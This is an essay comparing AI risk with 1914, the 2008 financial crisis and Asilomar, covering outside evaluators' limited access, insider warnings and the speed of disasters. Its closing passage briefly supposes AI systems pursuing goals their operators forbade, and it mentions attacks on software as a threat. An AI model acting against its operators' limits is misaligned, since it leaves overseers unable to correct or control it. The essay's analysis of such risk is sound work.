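| Had anything similar happened before? | Earlier wars, with weaker weapons | Earlier panics and slumps | The Depression, and Japan in the 1990s | Nothing close for AI that surpasses people |

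Outsiders' access to information about AI is most like their access in 1914, when a London broker could not know what the Kaiser had promised Austria. METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days at the company's invitation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, though METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of its drafting judgements, but it stands by its findings. Still, an evaluator that needs a company's goodwill is in something like the IMF's position with the Federal Reserve before 2008. Outsiders' confidence or alarm about AI should carry less weight than it would if they could demand the records.

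Public warnings from insiders are the clearest difference between the AI boom and the mortgage boom. It is harder to say how much they should raise our estimate of the danger, because insiders have been both right and wrong about new technologies. In 1945 scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb warned of a nuclear arms race, and one followed. In 1974 biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined the DNA of different species. They met the next year at Asilomar in California, agreed on precautions and resumed most of the work, and no epidemic resulted. Perhaps the precautions helped, but governments later relaxed many of them without harm. Two cases are far too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, but they show that such warnings are neither proof of danger nor mere publicity.

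Danger also grows differently in AI than in finance. In finance, the boom created debts that a fall in prices made unpayable. In AI, investment pays for more capable models, whose ability to find flaws in software can help a company's customers or its attackers. A crash in AI shares would hurt lenders but might slow the growth of the technical danger. It might also lead companies to cut spending on safety, so it might not reduce the danger overall.

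The right kind of precaution depends mostly on how fast a disaster unfolds and whether people can recover from it. In 2007 and 2008 central banks watched the crisis develop for more than a year and still let it get worse. An attack that lasts two and a half days leaves time only for responses that people prepared beforehand. Freethink's argument that engineers fix problems as they appear works for cars because a crash kills a few people and the survivors redesign the car. The argument also assumes that buyers notice the harm, but people used CFCs for decades because spray cans worked well and the damage fell on everyone. Trial and error would work, with serious harm along the way, for most of the accidents that forecasters expect from AI, such as a power grid failure, but not for a disaster that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake.

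### Is the comparison too loose?

Sceptics can object that this record should not persuade anyone about AI. Wars and bank runs happen because people react to one another. Governments mobilise because their neighbours do, and a bank can fail because its depositors expect it to. A computer program does not become dangerous because people lose confidence in it. Sceptics can also object that choosing three disasters for comparison decides the lesson in advance. Freethink instead compares AI with cars and company software, and Lewis compares it with two centuries of automation, in which new jobs replaced the old ones.

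The differences between AI and these earlier cases are a good objection to anyone who thinks AI will end like 1914, but the cases can still test a way of reasoning without predicting an outcome. Take the rule that a long record without disaster means safety. By that rule, Europe was safe in June 1914, and so was the space shuttle before its 25th flight. American airliners were also safe by that rule in 2024, which was true for flights that did not cross a helicopter route. The rule works only under the conditions that made the airlines' record convincing. AI does not yet meet those conditions, whether or not it resembles a war or a bank.

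The test can expose a bad rule, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. A starting estimate also depends on which technologies AI is compared with. Very few new technologies have caused systemic catastrophes, which supports the sceptics' low starting point. But few of those technologies could pursue a goal in ways their operators had forbidden, and none could do so as well as a skilled person, so there is almost no record for machines that can.
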